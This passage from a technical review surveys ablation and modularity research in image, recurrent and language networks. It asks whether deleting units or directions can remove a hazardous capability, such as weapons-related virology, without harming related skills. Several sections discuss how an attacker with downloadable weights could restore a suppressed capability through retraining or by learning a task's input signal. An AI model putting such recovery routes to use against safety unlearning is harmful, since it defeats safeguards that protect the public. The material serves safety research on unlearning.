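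Miao and Dobs then retrained the damaged network with the original images and training procedure. In some runs they ablated the filters only at the start, so training could bring them back into use. In others they kept the filters off throughout. Retraining restored face recognition in both cases, even when all the face and object filters, up to 40% of the layer, were permanently off. Accuracy fell below its original level only for a task they left out of the retraining.

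The recovered ability must have used other filters. VGG16 passes everything through its layers in order, so with the face filters off, information about faces could reach the output only through the other filters in the last convolutional layer. Retraining does not seem to have repurposed the object filters. When Miao and Dobs ablated those after retraining, object recognition declined about as much as it had in the original network. They did not establish which filters the retrained network used for faces, or whether those filters had become specialised for faces.

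A set of late filters can matter much more to one task than to another, and the network can still do without them after some training. A high segregation index therefore doesn't show that deleting those filters would permanently remove a capability. The ablation left all the earlier layers intact, including whatever they had learned about faces, so the retraining only had to build a new route from those layers to the output. An attacker would be in a similar position if a developer deleted late units from a model with downloadable weights.

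It is less clear how much work the attacker would face. Miao and Dobs retrained on the original datasets, which is more data than most attackers would have, and they do not report how long accuracy took to return. To distinguish suppression from removal, one would need to compare that time with how long a network that had never learned faces takes to learn them.

### Related tasks in other small networks

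So far, the evidence that related tasks share units at every depth comes from one network with nested labels and one control with random classes. In *Deep Neural Networks Provide Insights into Distinct and Shared Selectivity*, van Dyck and Dobs (2025) provide evidence on a more natural pair, faces and bodies, which usually appear together. They searched an AlexNet trained only to recognise objects for units that responded more strongly to faces than to any other kind of image, units that did the same for bodies, and mixed units that responded more strongly to both than to everything else. At most about 12% of the units in any layer were face-selective, and about 2% were mixed.

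The mixed units appeared early and became more prominent in later layers, whereas late separation would have made them less prominent. In intermediate layers, van Dyck and Dobs could identify both individual faces and parts of the body better from the mixed units than from non-selective ones. Selectivity also rose with depth, so the later layers were more specialised for people but still did not completely separate faces from bodies. These findings make it more likely that related tasks share units in late layers. However, they come from responses and decoding, which do not show that the network needs a unit, and they do not measure how much deleting units would impair performance.

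In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (October 2026) trained small networks with three hidden layers to compute five arithmetic rules from two numbers $a$ and $b$: $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$. The rules are related because they share inputs and because the last is the sum of $a^2$ and $ab$. Shi and colleagues silenced the weights one at a time and scored each layer by how far its important weights served a single rule. They trained 30 networks in each condition, so their averages are far more dependable than a result from a single network.

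With ordinary training, the median scores for the three layers were 0.278, 0.375 and 0.277, so the deepest layer was no more specialised than the first, as expected of related tasks. Shi and colleagues also trained with a penalty proportional to the absolute size of the weights, which pushes unneeded weights to zero. A mild penalty raised the deepest layer's score to 0.481 and a stronger one to 0.883, while the first layer remained comparatively unspecialised. Related tasks can therefore use separate units in the deepest layer if training penalises every connection.

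A penalty on the squared size of the weights, which shrinks them without eliminating them, produced much less specialisation in the deeper layers. Developers of large language models commonly use a penalty of this kind, called weight decay, so there is little reason to expect ordinary training to produce the separation that Shi and colleagues induced.

Their functional test also did the reverse of unlearning. They kept the weights selected for one rule and silenced the rest. The network could still apply that rule, but its performance on the others fell. This shows that the selected weights are enough for the rule. Unlearning requires that the other rules survive when those weights are removed, which the test doesn't establish because the selected weights could include some that several rules need.

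All of these results concern single units or weights, but two tasks can be separable even when no set of units separates them. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for separate directions in a layer's activity, each a weighted combination of many units. In one type of recurrent network, two tasks had a separation score of 0.00 when units were deleted and 0.47 when combinations of units were deleted. A low segregation index therefore rules out a clean deletion of units, but a clean deletion of combinations of units may still be possible. However, the two tasks had no computation in common, so the experiment does not show that related tasks also have separate directions.

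### The prediction for unlearning

Deleting a set of units spares another skill only if that skill makes little use of them. In the image networks, unrelated tasks make little use of each other's units in later layers, but share them more heavily in most earlier layers. Related tasks share units heavily at every depth. Deleting late units should therefore spare skills unrelated to the hazardous capability, but deleting units at any depth should harm closely related skills. For example, a developer who deleted late units to remove weapons knowledge could expect the model to keep its knowledge of law, which is unrelated, but lose much of its knowledge of ordinary virology, which is related.

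To illustrate the scale, suppose a model scores 70% on a four-option test of hazardous knowledge and 80% on a test of a neighbouring skill, and an ablation lowers the first score to the 25% expected from guessing. Suppose also that the index measures losses above chance and is the same in both directions. The neighbouring skill would then fall as follows.

| Segregation index | Where Dobs and colleagues found it | Neighbouring skill after deletion |
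|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Faces and objects, last convolutional layer | 72% |
| 0.33 | Faces and objects, about the sixth convolutional layer | 53% |
| 0.01 | Classes split at random | 26% |

Only the first of these models would be much use to a biology student. The example favors deletion because it applies the index to complete removal, which ablating face filters did not come close to achieving.

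Results from two small image networks can support the direction of this prediction but not its numbers. Each network learned two tasks from a fixed list of classes. A language model learns thousands of skills at once, and it may store hazardous biology, a tiny part of its training data, differently from a task that fills half the training set. Depth also means something different in most language models, where each layer adds its result to a running total available to all later layers, so information can bypass a layer, which VGG16 does not allow.

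A more serious difficulty is that a hazardous capability and its neighbours probably lie somewhere between the extremes. Nested labels and randomly divided classes are about as closely related as two tasks can be, while faces and objects are far apart. Food and cars seem to fall in between, and based on the image experiments, we would expect such pairs to separate only partially, with an unknown amount of harm. Measuring transfer between separately trained models, as Dobs and colleagues did for faces and objects, would be one way to estimate how closely a particular pair is related before trying to separate it.

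Deletion could also be easier than the prediction implies, because a specialised skill can draw on knowledge that the general skill beneath it doesn't need. If the hazardous part of the knowledge consists mainly of extra facts and steps that ordinary biology never uses, some units may serve those alone. An experiment would refute the prediction if deleting such units reduced performance on a sound test of the hazard to chance and left expert-level virology intact.

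## Does the depth pattern hold beyond two-task image networks?

The prediction that deleting late units spares unrelated skills rests mainly on two image networks that each learned two tasks. Researchers have looked for the same pattern in networks that process sound, in networks with many more tasks and in recurrent networks, where depth has no clear meaning. Tasks often share early layers and separate in late ones, but the exceptions suggest that depth does not determine whether two tasks share units.

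### Where a network can split

Researchers can build the separation into the network instead of ablating units, then measure how that affects performance. They train several networks on two tasks. Each network starts with shared layers and splits into one branch per task, with the depth of the split varying across networks. If the tasks need different late features, the networks that split last should do worse.

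Kell, Yamins and colleagues, in *A task-optimized neural network replicates human auditory behavior, predicts brain responses*, ran this test on speech and music. One task was to identify which of 587 words occurred in the middle of a two-second speech recording, and the other was to assign a two-second music clip to one of 41 genres. After trying nearly 200 designs on each task alone, they found that the same 12-layer design was best for both. They then trained seven versions of it on the two tasks together, varying how many layers the tasks shared. Two fully separate pathways did better than a network that shared everything up to the classification layers, though they had nearly twice as many parameters. Sharing a few early layers reduced performance almost not at all. The tasks could share up to seven layers without a significant loss, which left five separate layers for each.

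Speech and music follow the same pattern as the image tasks. The exact position of the split is less informative, because a larger test could have detected smaller losses and placed the split earlier.

Dobs, Kell and colleagues (2019) repeated the test on faces and objects in *Why Are Face and Object Processing Segregated in the Human Brain?* and got a different result. Networks that split late were less accurate than separate networks, by a small but statistically significant margin. When the two tasks shared every layer before the output, accuracy was 93.99% on faces and 55.37% on objects, compared with 94.60% and 57.22% for separate networks. Either the tasks used the same features, or the shared layers had developed separate units for each task without being designed to. The group's later ablation experiments, which gave a segregation index of 0.75 in the last convolutional layer, support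 the second explanation.

Two tasks can therefore share a layer with almost no loss in performance and still use largely different units within it. A branching experiment measures how much the tasks interfere with each other, and a wide layer may have room for both. The experiment can't show whether deleting one task's units would harm the other, so it is weaker evidence about unlearning than ablation.

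### Choosing branches by task similarity

With more than two tasks, a designer also has to decide which tasks should share layers and up to what depth. Vandenhende, Georgoulis and colleagues automated this choice in *Branched Multi-Task Networks* (2019). They call two tasks related if networks trained separately on each task rely on similar features, and they measure this similarity at several depths.

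They show the same images to both networks. Let $f_d^t(a)$ be the activity at depth $d$ that image $a$ produces in the network for task $t$. The dissimilarity of two images $a$ and $b$ is one minus the correlation $\rho$ between their activities,

$$R_d^t(a,b)=1-\rho\big(f_d^t(a),f_d^t(b)\big),$$

and the affinity of tasks $i$ and $j$ at that depth is the rank correlation between their two lists of dissimilarities:

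$$A_{d,i,j}=r_s\big(R_d^{i},R_d^{j}\big).$$

Affinity is high when the same pairs of images have similar representations in both networks. Because the method compares pairs of images, it doesn't need to match units across networks, but it also can't show which units a joint network would share.

Vandenhende and colleagues first measured task affinity on street photographs, with three tasks: labelling each pixel by type of object, separating individual objects and estimating distance. Affinity fell with depth. All three tasks concern the layout of the same street, so even tasks that most people would call related can have less in common in late layers than in early ones. Some of the fall may come from the networks' random starting weights, however, since two networks trained on the same task from different starting weights also differ. Testing this would require comparing the fall with that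 difference.

The method then considers every tree of branches within a limit on parameters and picks the one that keeps the most similar tasks together. Vandenhende and colleagues compared it with an older method, fully-adaptive feature sharing, which starts with all layers shared and adds branches one layer at a time. The older method groups tasks that find the same examples easy or hard. The table gives results for five tasks on indoor scenes, including edge detection and scene classification. The last column is the average change in performance relative to five separate networks.

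| Network | Parameters (millions) | Change per task |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate networks | 224 | 0 |
| One shared encoder | 130 | −22.5% |
| Branches by similar features | 188 | −12.7% |
| Branches by similar difficulty | 188 | −48.3% |
| Branches by similar features | 196 | −4.9% |
| Branches by similar difficulty | 196 | −8.5% |

At 188 million parameters, a poor choice of branches did far more harm than sharing the whole encoder. Which tasks share a layer can therefore matter more than how many layers they share. *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020), a survey, describes later methods that learn the branches without first calculating similarity scores.

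None of this work could have found tasks that separate in early layers and share later ones. Vandenhende and colleagues assume that the network is a tree whose branches never rejoin, so in every network they build, tasks share the early layers and can't share again once they separate.

Two recent studies measured specialisation unit by unit. *Simplifying Multi-Task Architectures Through Task-Specific Normalization* (2025) gives each task its own learned scaling of every filter, and counts a filter as specialised if one task accounts for more than half of its importance. In SegNet, an image network, the percentage of specialised filters rose with depth. But plain hard sharing doesn't let each task scale the filters separately, so the tasks may have separated more here than they would under hard sharing.

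*From Heads to Neurons* (2026) tests two models that handle both images and text. It lists the neurons critical to each of four tasks: answering questions about an image, reading the text in it, captioning it and retrieval. In both models, most of the critical neurons were on only one list, and their density varied with depth and task. The small overlap is informative only when compared with chance, because short lists rarely overlap anyway. If each list held a random 1% of the neurons, a neuron on one list would be missing from the other three about 97% of the time ($0.99^3$).

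### Tasks that share late layers

An autoencoder compresses an image through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. In *Joint auto-encoders*, Epstein, Meir and Michaeli (2017) linked two autoencoders for different sets of images. Each had a private branch and a common branch, and the common branches shared weights at a chosen depth. The researchers then tested how much one set of labelled handwritten digits helped the network classify another set with few labels.

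When the two sets were the digits 0–4 and 5–9 from the same collection, the depth of the shared layer hardly mattered. When the digits came from two collections, MNIST and USPS, sharing the fifth layer instead of the third raised accuracy from 84.8% to 87.6% in one direction and from 83.2% to 86.9% in the other. These gains are within the margins of 3.2 and 5.2 points that Epstein and colleagues give for the better results, so they are weak evidence. Epstein and colleagues' reasoning is more convincing. Images from the two collections have different dimensions and can't enter the same first layer, but recognising a seven is the same problem in both. The early layers can turn each kind of image into a common form, which the later layers can use for both.

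Sharing need not happen at matching depths either. In an ordinary network the third layer always comes third. Meyerson and Miikkulainen (2017), in *Beyond Shared Hierarchies*, let each task use any of $D$ shared layers at any depth. At depth $k$, task $i$ passes its current activity through every layer $W_j$ and takes a weighted average of the results:

$$y_i^{k}=\sum_{j=1}^{D}s_{ijk}\,\phi\big(W_j\,y_i^{k-1}\big),\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{D}s_{ijk}=1.$$

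Training sets the weights $s_{ijk}$ along with the layers' parameters. This flexible order cut the error from 27.2% to 23.2% on characters from 50 alphabets, with each alphabet as a task, and from 10.2% to 8.8% on 40 facial attributes.

The order of the layers still mattered. When Meyerson and Miikkulainen gave each alphabet a random fixed order, the error rose to 32.6%. The flexible network used some layers mostly early and others mostly late, but a layer used mainly at the start was still used substantially later on, so the same operation can evidently be useful at several stages of a task.

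Some designers of language networks use a similar order, training simple tasks, such as labelling parts of speech, at early layers and harder tasks at later layers. Meyerson and Miikkulainen note that this approach can be sensitive to the choice and order of tasks.

These results fit together if tasks share units wherever they need the same computation, and depth is only a proxy for where the tasks differ. Naming people and naming objects both start from photographs but end in different labels, so those tasks separate in later layers. The two digit collections have the same labels but different images, so their networks can separate in early layers and share units in later ones.

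This weakens the case for looking for hazardous knowledge in the last layers of a language model. Questions about weapons and ordinary virology are both text, and so are their answers, which the model produces through the same output layer. If the model handles the two topics differently, it may do so in its middle layers, and its last layers could be as widely shared as its first.

### Tasks made of common parts

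A recurrent network repeatedly updates one set of units, using their previous activity as part of the input. It has no early or late layers to divide between tasks, so any separation has to arise among those units.

Neuroscientists trained a recurrent network with 256 units on 20 tasks, most of them common in animal experiments. An input signal indicated which task to perform. Some tasks required a response in the direction of a stimulus, others in the opposite direction, and others after a delay or a comparison. For each unit and task, the researchers calculated the task variance, or how much the unit's activity varied across the possible stimuli. They then grouped units with similar patterns of task variance and found about 15 clusters.

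The clusters corresponded to steps that several tasks shared. Silencing one cluster impaired performance on the tasks that required a response in the opposite direction. Another cluster was active both when the network compared a stimulus with a remembered one and when it chose between stimuli without a delay.

In two of the tasks, the network received two kinds of stimulus and had to judge one kind while ignoring the other. One group of units was active mainly in the first task, a second group mainly in the second, and a third group in both. Silencing the first group eliminated the network's ability to do the first task and left the other decision tasks intact, while silencing the third group impaired all of them. The first task could therefore be deleted without harming a closely related one, contrary to what the results from image networks would suggest. This worked because the first task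 had its own step for selecting the right kind of stimulus. Both tasks then used the same units to reach a decision, so here too the tasks were separate in early processing and shared units only later.

Another pair of tasks fits the hopeful case in which a hazardous capability needs everything that ordinary virology needs and something more. Every unit that took part in a simple decision task also took part in the delayed version of that task, so the simple task used a subset of the delayed task's units. This evidence comes from the units' activity, not from ablation.

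Some tasks may share all their steps with other tasks. Yang, Cole and Rajan (2019), in *How to study the neural mechanisms of multiple tasks*, describe a set of 64 tasks, each combining one of four sensory parts, one of four logical parts and one of four motor parts. Suppose a network has a separate group of units for each of these 12 parts. The network would be modular but have no units specific to one task, because each part serves 16 tasks. Deleting any group to remove one task would also remove 15 others.

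A hazardous capability could be a combination of this kind. For example, working out why an experiment failed may take the same skills whether the experiment is benign or dangerous. But a particular fact may be useful for only one purpose, and the recurrent networks had few facts to memorise. Their results are therefore better evidence about the skills in a hazardous capability than about its factual content, which is most of what WMDP measures.

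### Reusing the parts

*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) examined how these clusters work, using similar networks and 15 tasks. Driscoll and colleagues looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that stay the same over time. A ring of fixed points, one for each direction, can store a direction because the activity settles at one point and stays there. They call this kind of structure a dynamical motif. Several memory tasks used the same ring, and silencing a cluster damaged the tasks that needed its motif while largely sparing the rest.

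Driscoll and colleagues tested whether small networks reuse motifs because they have no room for separate ones. They trained networks nearly ten times as large on two related tasks, and those networks still shared motifs. Making a model larger will not necessarily give each capability its own units.

Reuse also makes some capabilities easy to restore. Driscoll and colleagues trained a network on every task except one, which was to remember a stimulus and then respond in the opposite direction. They then froze all the connections between units and trained only the input signal for the missing task, and the network learned it. Prior training on two tasks that supplied the necessary motifs worked about as well as training on all 14. Without the motif for opposite responses, learning was much slower or failed.

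In a network with 256 units, that signal consists of 256 numbers. A developer who removed only the link between a task and its motifs would suppress the task, but an attacker could restore it by learning those few numbers. Deleting the motifs would make recovery harder but would damage every other task that used them.

Three of the 15 tasks were not recombinations, though. Each had a stage with its own cluster, apparently because the computation was so unlike the others. For two of them, training only the input signal worked less well than training the whole network. Units that serve one unusual computation are therefore the best targets for deletion, because removing them should do little harm to other tasks and should be harder to undo.

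### When separation does not follow units

The non-linear function inside each unit partly determines whether clusters of units appear at all. The neuroscientists who trained the 20-task network also trained 256 networks with different settings. More than 80% of the networks whose units had no upper limit on their output developed more than five clusters. About 80% of the networks that used the tanh function, which levels off at −1 and 1, or a version of it without negative values, had only two clusters, the minimum the method allowed.

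Driscoll and colleagues found similar clusters in tanh networks, but these were spread over combinations of units. They argue that when outputs can only be positive and training penalises high activity, the network does best when conflicting motifs use different units. This can't be the whole explanation, because a version of tanh with no negative outputs also produced few clusters.

Saha and colleagues studied networks with and without an upper limit on unit output. In a tanh network, which has such a limit, they could separate two unrelated tasks only by deleting combinations of units. About 30% of that network's units specialised in one task, compared with 74% in a network without the limit.

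Some evidence suggests that related tasks also separate in this way. Schwartz, O'Nell and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Classical View*, trained networks to recognise either a person's identity or their facial expression. Networks trained on one task also developed features useful for the other. Across successive layers, the directions of activity that distinguished identities became closer to perpendicular to those that distinguished expressions. Information for two related tasks can therefore be easier to separate in late layers than in early ones. Even if the directions are perpendicular, removing those for one task may still harm the other, because later computations may combine them.

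### Specialised units without task heads

Most of the networks so far had a separate output or an explicit signal for each task. A language model usually has neither, so it matters whether specialised units develop when a network has a single objective and no labels. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, trained an AlexNet on ImageNet photographs without labels for faces, places or any other category. Its only objective was to produce similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph while keeping the numbers in the output as independent of one another as possible.

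Prince and colleagues then looked for units that responded selectively to faces, bodies, scenes or written words, and found all four kinds. The proportion of selective units tended to rise with depth. In the first fully connected layer, 35.7% of units were selective for one of the four categories, compared with 14.6% in an untrained network. Units can therefore specialise without a task head or a designer who has defined the task.

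Prince and colleagues froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its final features to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet categories. They then silenced all the face-selective units. In the ten categories that suffered most, top-5 accuracy fell by an average of 53.2 percentage points. Silencing the scene-selective units instead had little effect on those ten categories, raising their accuracy by an average of 2.4 points. Prince and colleagues chose the ten categories using different images from those used to measure the damage, so chance variation in the selection images did not inflate the measured drop.

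Silencing a group of units reduced accuracy more for categories that normally activated the group more strongly, with an average correlation of −0.57. Random groups of the same size showed no such relationship. Morcos and colleagues found that selectivity was a poor guide to importance, but they ablated units one at a time, leaving similar units to compensate. Activity may be a better guide when researchers remove the whole group.

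ImageNet has no category for faces, so the experiment measured the loss of related skills rather than of face recognition itself. Some dog breeds were among the worst affected categories. The network also got worse at recognising seat belts and cradles, probably because people often appear in those photographs. A developer who deleted the face units to stop the network recognising people would have kept its ability to recognise scenes but lost much of its ability to tell certain dog breeds apart.

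## Are capabilities laid out by depth in language models?

Nearly all large language models are transformers, and two features of transformers make depth mean something different than it did in the image networks. Each layer of a transformer adds to one running state, whereas each layer of the image networks replaced the previous layer's output with its own. A single output layer then turns the transformer's final state into a prediction, whatever the task.

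### The running state

For every token it reads, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network with one hidden layer that works on one token at a time. Both parts add their output to the state. Leaving aside some rescaling, the state after the last of $L$ layers is

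$$x_L=x_0+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(a_l+m_l),$$

where $x_0$ is the token's starting vector, and $a_l$ and $m_l$ are what the attention part and the MLP of layer $l$ add. The output layer holds one learned vector $u_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary. It scores that token as a candidate for the next word by $z_t=u_t\cdot x_L$.

A language model's "neurons" are usually the hidden units of its MLPs. Each neuron adds a fixed vector $w_j$, multiplied by the neuron's activation $h_j$, to the state (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Its direct effect on the score of token $t$ is therefore $h_j\,(u_t\cdot w_j)$, whichever layer it is in. Unless it is in the last layer, a neuron also has indirect effects, because later layers read the state it has changed.

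The product $u_t\cdot w_j$ corresponds to $v_{kj}$, the connection from a unit to the head of task $k$ in Caruana's network, but it is specific to a token rather than a task. A last-layer neuron that raises the score of "plasmid" matters wherever that word comes next, whether in a school textbook or a description of a weapon. Late neurons could therefore be specific to a vocabulary. That would separate virology from law, but hazardous and ordinary virology use much the same words.

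WMDP and MMLU also overlap because both are multiple-choice tests with answers A to D, so a neuron in a late layer that makes one letter more likely affects both. Deleting a group of such neurons could lower the WMDP score without removing any knowledge of biology.

What a neuron's output means may also depend little on the neuron's layer. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Neurons in late layers can still specialise, but there is less reason to expect this when all tasks draw their outputs from the same vocabulary.

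### A small set of units that every task needs

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, looked for specialised units with a method that neuroscientists use to find the language areas of the brain. They counted each number in the running state after each layer as a unit, which gives 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units in Llama-3 8B. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and selected the units whose activity was most reliably higher for the sentences. In ten models of up to 13 billion parameters, they set the selected units to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing random units.

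In Llama-2 7B, removing 163 language units (the top 0.125% of units) cut the average score on three language benchmarks from 72.4% to 51.6%, while removing 163 random units left it at 72.5%. Across the ten models, the effect size (the change in score divided by the spread of the scores) was 0.8 for language units and 0.1 for random ones. The effect varied considerably between models, and Llama-3.1 8B lost less than two points when the same number of units was removed.

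Removing 1% of the units nearly eliminated some abilities, so a very small part of a language model can evidently be necessary for a capability. One benchmark asks which of two nearly identical sentences is correct English, so guessing scores 50%. Llama-2 7B's score fell from 85.6% to 56.0%, and that of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, fell from 81.1% to 51.6%. By comparison, the face network still recognised 30% of people after losing a fifth of the filters in its last convolutional layer.

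These units are selective for language, but they can't be removed cleanly because every task given to the model as text depends on them. AlKhamissi and colleagues say that without its language units, a model can't understand a question on any subject. People with damage to the brain's language areas, by contrast, can often still do arithmetic.

The same method worked less well for narrower skills. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared hard sums with easy ones to find reasoning units, and ten stories about mistaken beliefs with ten about outdated photographs or maps to find social units. They then removed the top 1% of each set and tested the models on four-option mathematics problems and two-option questions about characters' beliefs. They report specialised reasoning units in three of ten models and specialised social units in four.

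| Model and test | Intact | Selected 1% removed | Random 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, language | 72.4% | 40.4% | 70.9% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini, mathematics | 40.3% | 32.1% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, mathematics | 48.8% | 39.8% | 39.4% |
| Mistral 7B, mistaken beliefs | 79.2% | 64.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, mistaken beliefs | 81.8% | 77.1% | 46.9% |

In Qwen2.5 3B, ablating random units lowered mathematics scores as much as ablating the selected ones, and lowered scores on questions about beliefs far more. Some models had no measurable mathematical skill to remove. Falcon 7B scored 24.8% on the mathematics test before any ablation, and guessing scores 25%. Even the positive results are doubtful. AlKhamissi and colleagues expected a true reasoning network to matter more for harder problems, and they count Phi-3.5 Mini among the models that show this, but its score fell by 14 points on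 the easiest problems and by less than 5 on the hardest.

They found that the language and reasoning units clustered in particular layers more than the social units did. The small number of stories may explain the difference, as they suggest. Depth is also hard to infer from such a map because a number in the state after layer 20 is the sum of everything the first 20 layers added to it. A strong contrast there need not come from layer 20. Setting that number to zero also erases the earlier layers' contributions, whereas setting an MLP neuron to zero removes only what that neuron adds.

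### Neurons that matter to a task

Leng and Xiong (2024), in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, trained Llama-2 7B further on a mixture of tasks. For each task, they used gradients to estimate how much the loss would change without each MLP neuron, then switched off the 10% with the largest estimated effect. The average score on six classification tasks fell from 87.7 to 76.0, compared with 84.8 when they switched off random neurons. On six text-generation tasks, it fell from 45.6 to 32.0, compared with 42.3 for random neurons.

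The ranking finds neurons that matter more than most to a task, but it doesn't isolate the task. On a test of whether two similar sentences mean the same thing, accuracy fell from 91.6% to 70.2%, still well above guessing between two answers. Leng and Xiong call the selected neurons task-specific, but they chose them for their importance to one task and did not exclude neurons that other tasks also needed, so a neuron that all twelve tasks needed would appear on all twelve lists.

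Leng and Xiong also trained only the selected neurons on some tasks and tested the model on others. The more neurons they trained, the more the lists for different tasks overlapped, and the better the training generally transferred. Some overlap comes from list length alone, since two random lists that each hold half the neurons share about half their entries. They report that a control for the number of trained neurons supported the link between overlap and transfer. However, training on classification did not transfer to writing, so shared neurons were not enough for transfer.

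For each layer, they compared the weights of the neurons important to one task with the weights of those important to another. The similarity changed with depth in a different way than in either image network. Among classification tasks, it was low in the first layers, rose from a certain depth, and fell back to about its starting level in the last layers. Writing tasks showed a similar pattern, but the rise came at a different depth. If similar weights mean shared processing, tasks share the most processing in the middle layers and less in the first and last layers.

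That would leave some room for tasks to separate in later layers, but the measure is indirect. Two tasks' neurons may have similar weights because they are the same neurons or because different neurons do similar work. Deleting one task's neurons would spare the other task only if the neurons are different. The tasks also differ mainly in what the model has to do with a text, such as judging the sentiment of a review or comparing two sentences. A question about weapons and one about ordinary virology may instead require the same operation on different facts.

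### Skills without a fixed location

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) wanted to keep one skill and discard the rest, which would be easy if different skills used different neurons.

They first built an artificial task in which it was clear what each skill required. The input was a string of ones and zeros. Some of its digits selected one or more subtasks, and the network had to output whether the number of ones at those subtasks' positions was odd or even. The skills formed two families, each with three simple subtasks and one that combined all three. Both families involved the same kind of calculation, but they used different input positions and so shared no intermediate results.

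Michaud and colleagues then removed the neurons that mattered least to the first family's combined skill, as many as they could while still being able to restore that skill with brief retraining. Retraining could often recover some of the second family's combined skill too. It was too short to teach such a skill from scratch, so part of its mechanism must have survived in the neurons they kept.

How much the families overlapped depended on the network's random starting weights. In some networks, the same procedure removed the second family completely. The image experiments relied on single trained networks, so their results may also depend on the starting weights. Two copies of a language model trained from different starting weights might also differ in how cleanly a capability can be separated from others.

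Another of their experiments is more encouraging. They trained 40 networks on four simple subtasks and the combination of all four, and 27 learned the combination. When they trained 40 networks on the combination alone, none learned it. Networks with two hidden layers learned it faster and somewhat more often than networks with one. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first layer computes the answers to the subtasks and the second combines them. If so, the combined skill would have its own part late in the network, and deleting that part would spare the simple skills. They did not try this deletion, and a hazardous capability might not have such a tidy structure.

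They then tried to keep only the ability to predict Python code in Llama-3.2 1B, a small language model. They ranked its MLP neurons by estimated importance to Python, removed the least important ones and retrained the model on Python. After moderate retraining, it did no better than a model from which they had removed random neurons.

This does not necessarily contradict Leng and Xiong's finding that selected neurons matter more than random ones. Leng and Xiong measured the damage immediately, whereas Michaud and colleagues measured it after retraining, which can hide a difference in the initial damage. Michaud and colleagues' result does suggest that there was no separate group of Python neurons, or at least none that their ranking could find. They tested the narrowed models only on Python, so it is unclear which other skills the models had lost. They also note that a more sophisticated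 way of choosing neurons might work better.

In the artificial task, Michaud and colleagues could force the skills apart with further training on the first family. They penalised the size of each neuron's set of weights,

$$R(\theta)=\sum_{g}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in g}\theta_i^2},$$

where $g$ runs over the neurons and $i$ over the weights that belong to one neuron. Because of the square root, the penalty pushes whole neurons to zero where they are of little use. Afterwards, short retraining could not restore the second family's combined skill at any level of pruning. As in Shi and colleagues' arithmetic networks, the separation came from a deliberate change to the training.

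### More features than neurons

Superposition is a well-known theory of why skills would be tangled up in this way. It is one explanation for why many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that neurons are not the natural unit for understanding a network. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity is an observation and can have other causes.

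According to the theory of superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations. Two neurons allow only two directions at right angles, but three features can fit if the network tolerates some interference. Let the features be

$$A=(0,\,1),\qquad B=(-0.87,\,-0.5),\qquad C=(0.87,\,-0.5).$$

When only $A$ is present, the activity along $B$ is −0.5, and the network can ignore negative values. This works as long as the features rarely occur together.

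Suppose $B$ is the hazardous feature. Deleting the first neuron turns both $B$ and $C$ into (0, −0.5), which makes them indistinguishable. Deleting the second erases $A$ and leaves $B$ easy to recognise. Deleting neurons therefore cannot remove $B$ alone. Removing the direction of $B$ from the activity erases $B$, while $A$ and $C$ keep three quarters of their strength. If superposition is common, researchers should therefore delete directions instead of neurons, though this will still weaken unrelated features a little.

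In October 2026, Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed this account, arguing that researchers had misread the classic examples of superposition. Many of those examples came from InceptionV1, an image network in which almost no neuron in the last layer seemed to make sense. Cammarata found that with ordinary improvements to the design, and the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. From a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, 7% have two related functions and 2–4% remain unexplained. The audit counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and the percentages depend on what counts as a single function. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

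In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They could also use short descriptions of neurons to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, compared with random text. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts.

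*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply posted on LessWrong, extended the first of these tests to 23 open models. At the same 2.9% rise in loss, the share of neurons a model needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The reply also found that the neurons inside experts looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them. In two models, sorting the tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so the sorting accounted for much of the apparent selectivity.

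Both sets of figures are for single tokens, but a capability involves many. If one token requires 8% of the neurons and the next requires a different 8%, a few pages of virology could use a large part of the model. A capability could therefore be spread widely even if few neurons are active on each token.

### One meaning, many capabilities

A neuron can have one clear meaning and still be useful for many capabilities. So even if Cammarata is right about most neurons, it doesn't follow that anyone can delete a capability by deleting neurons.

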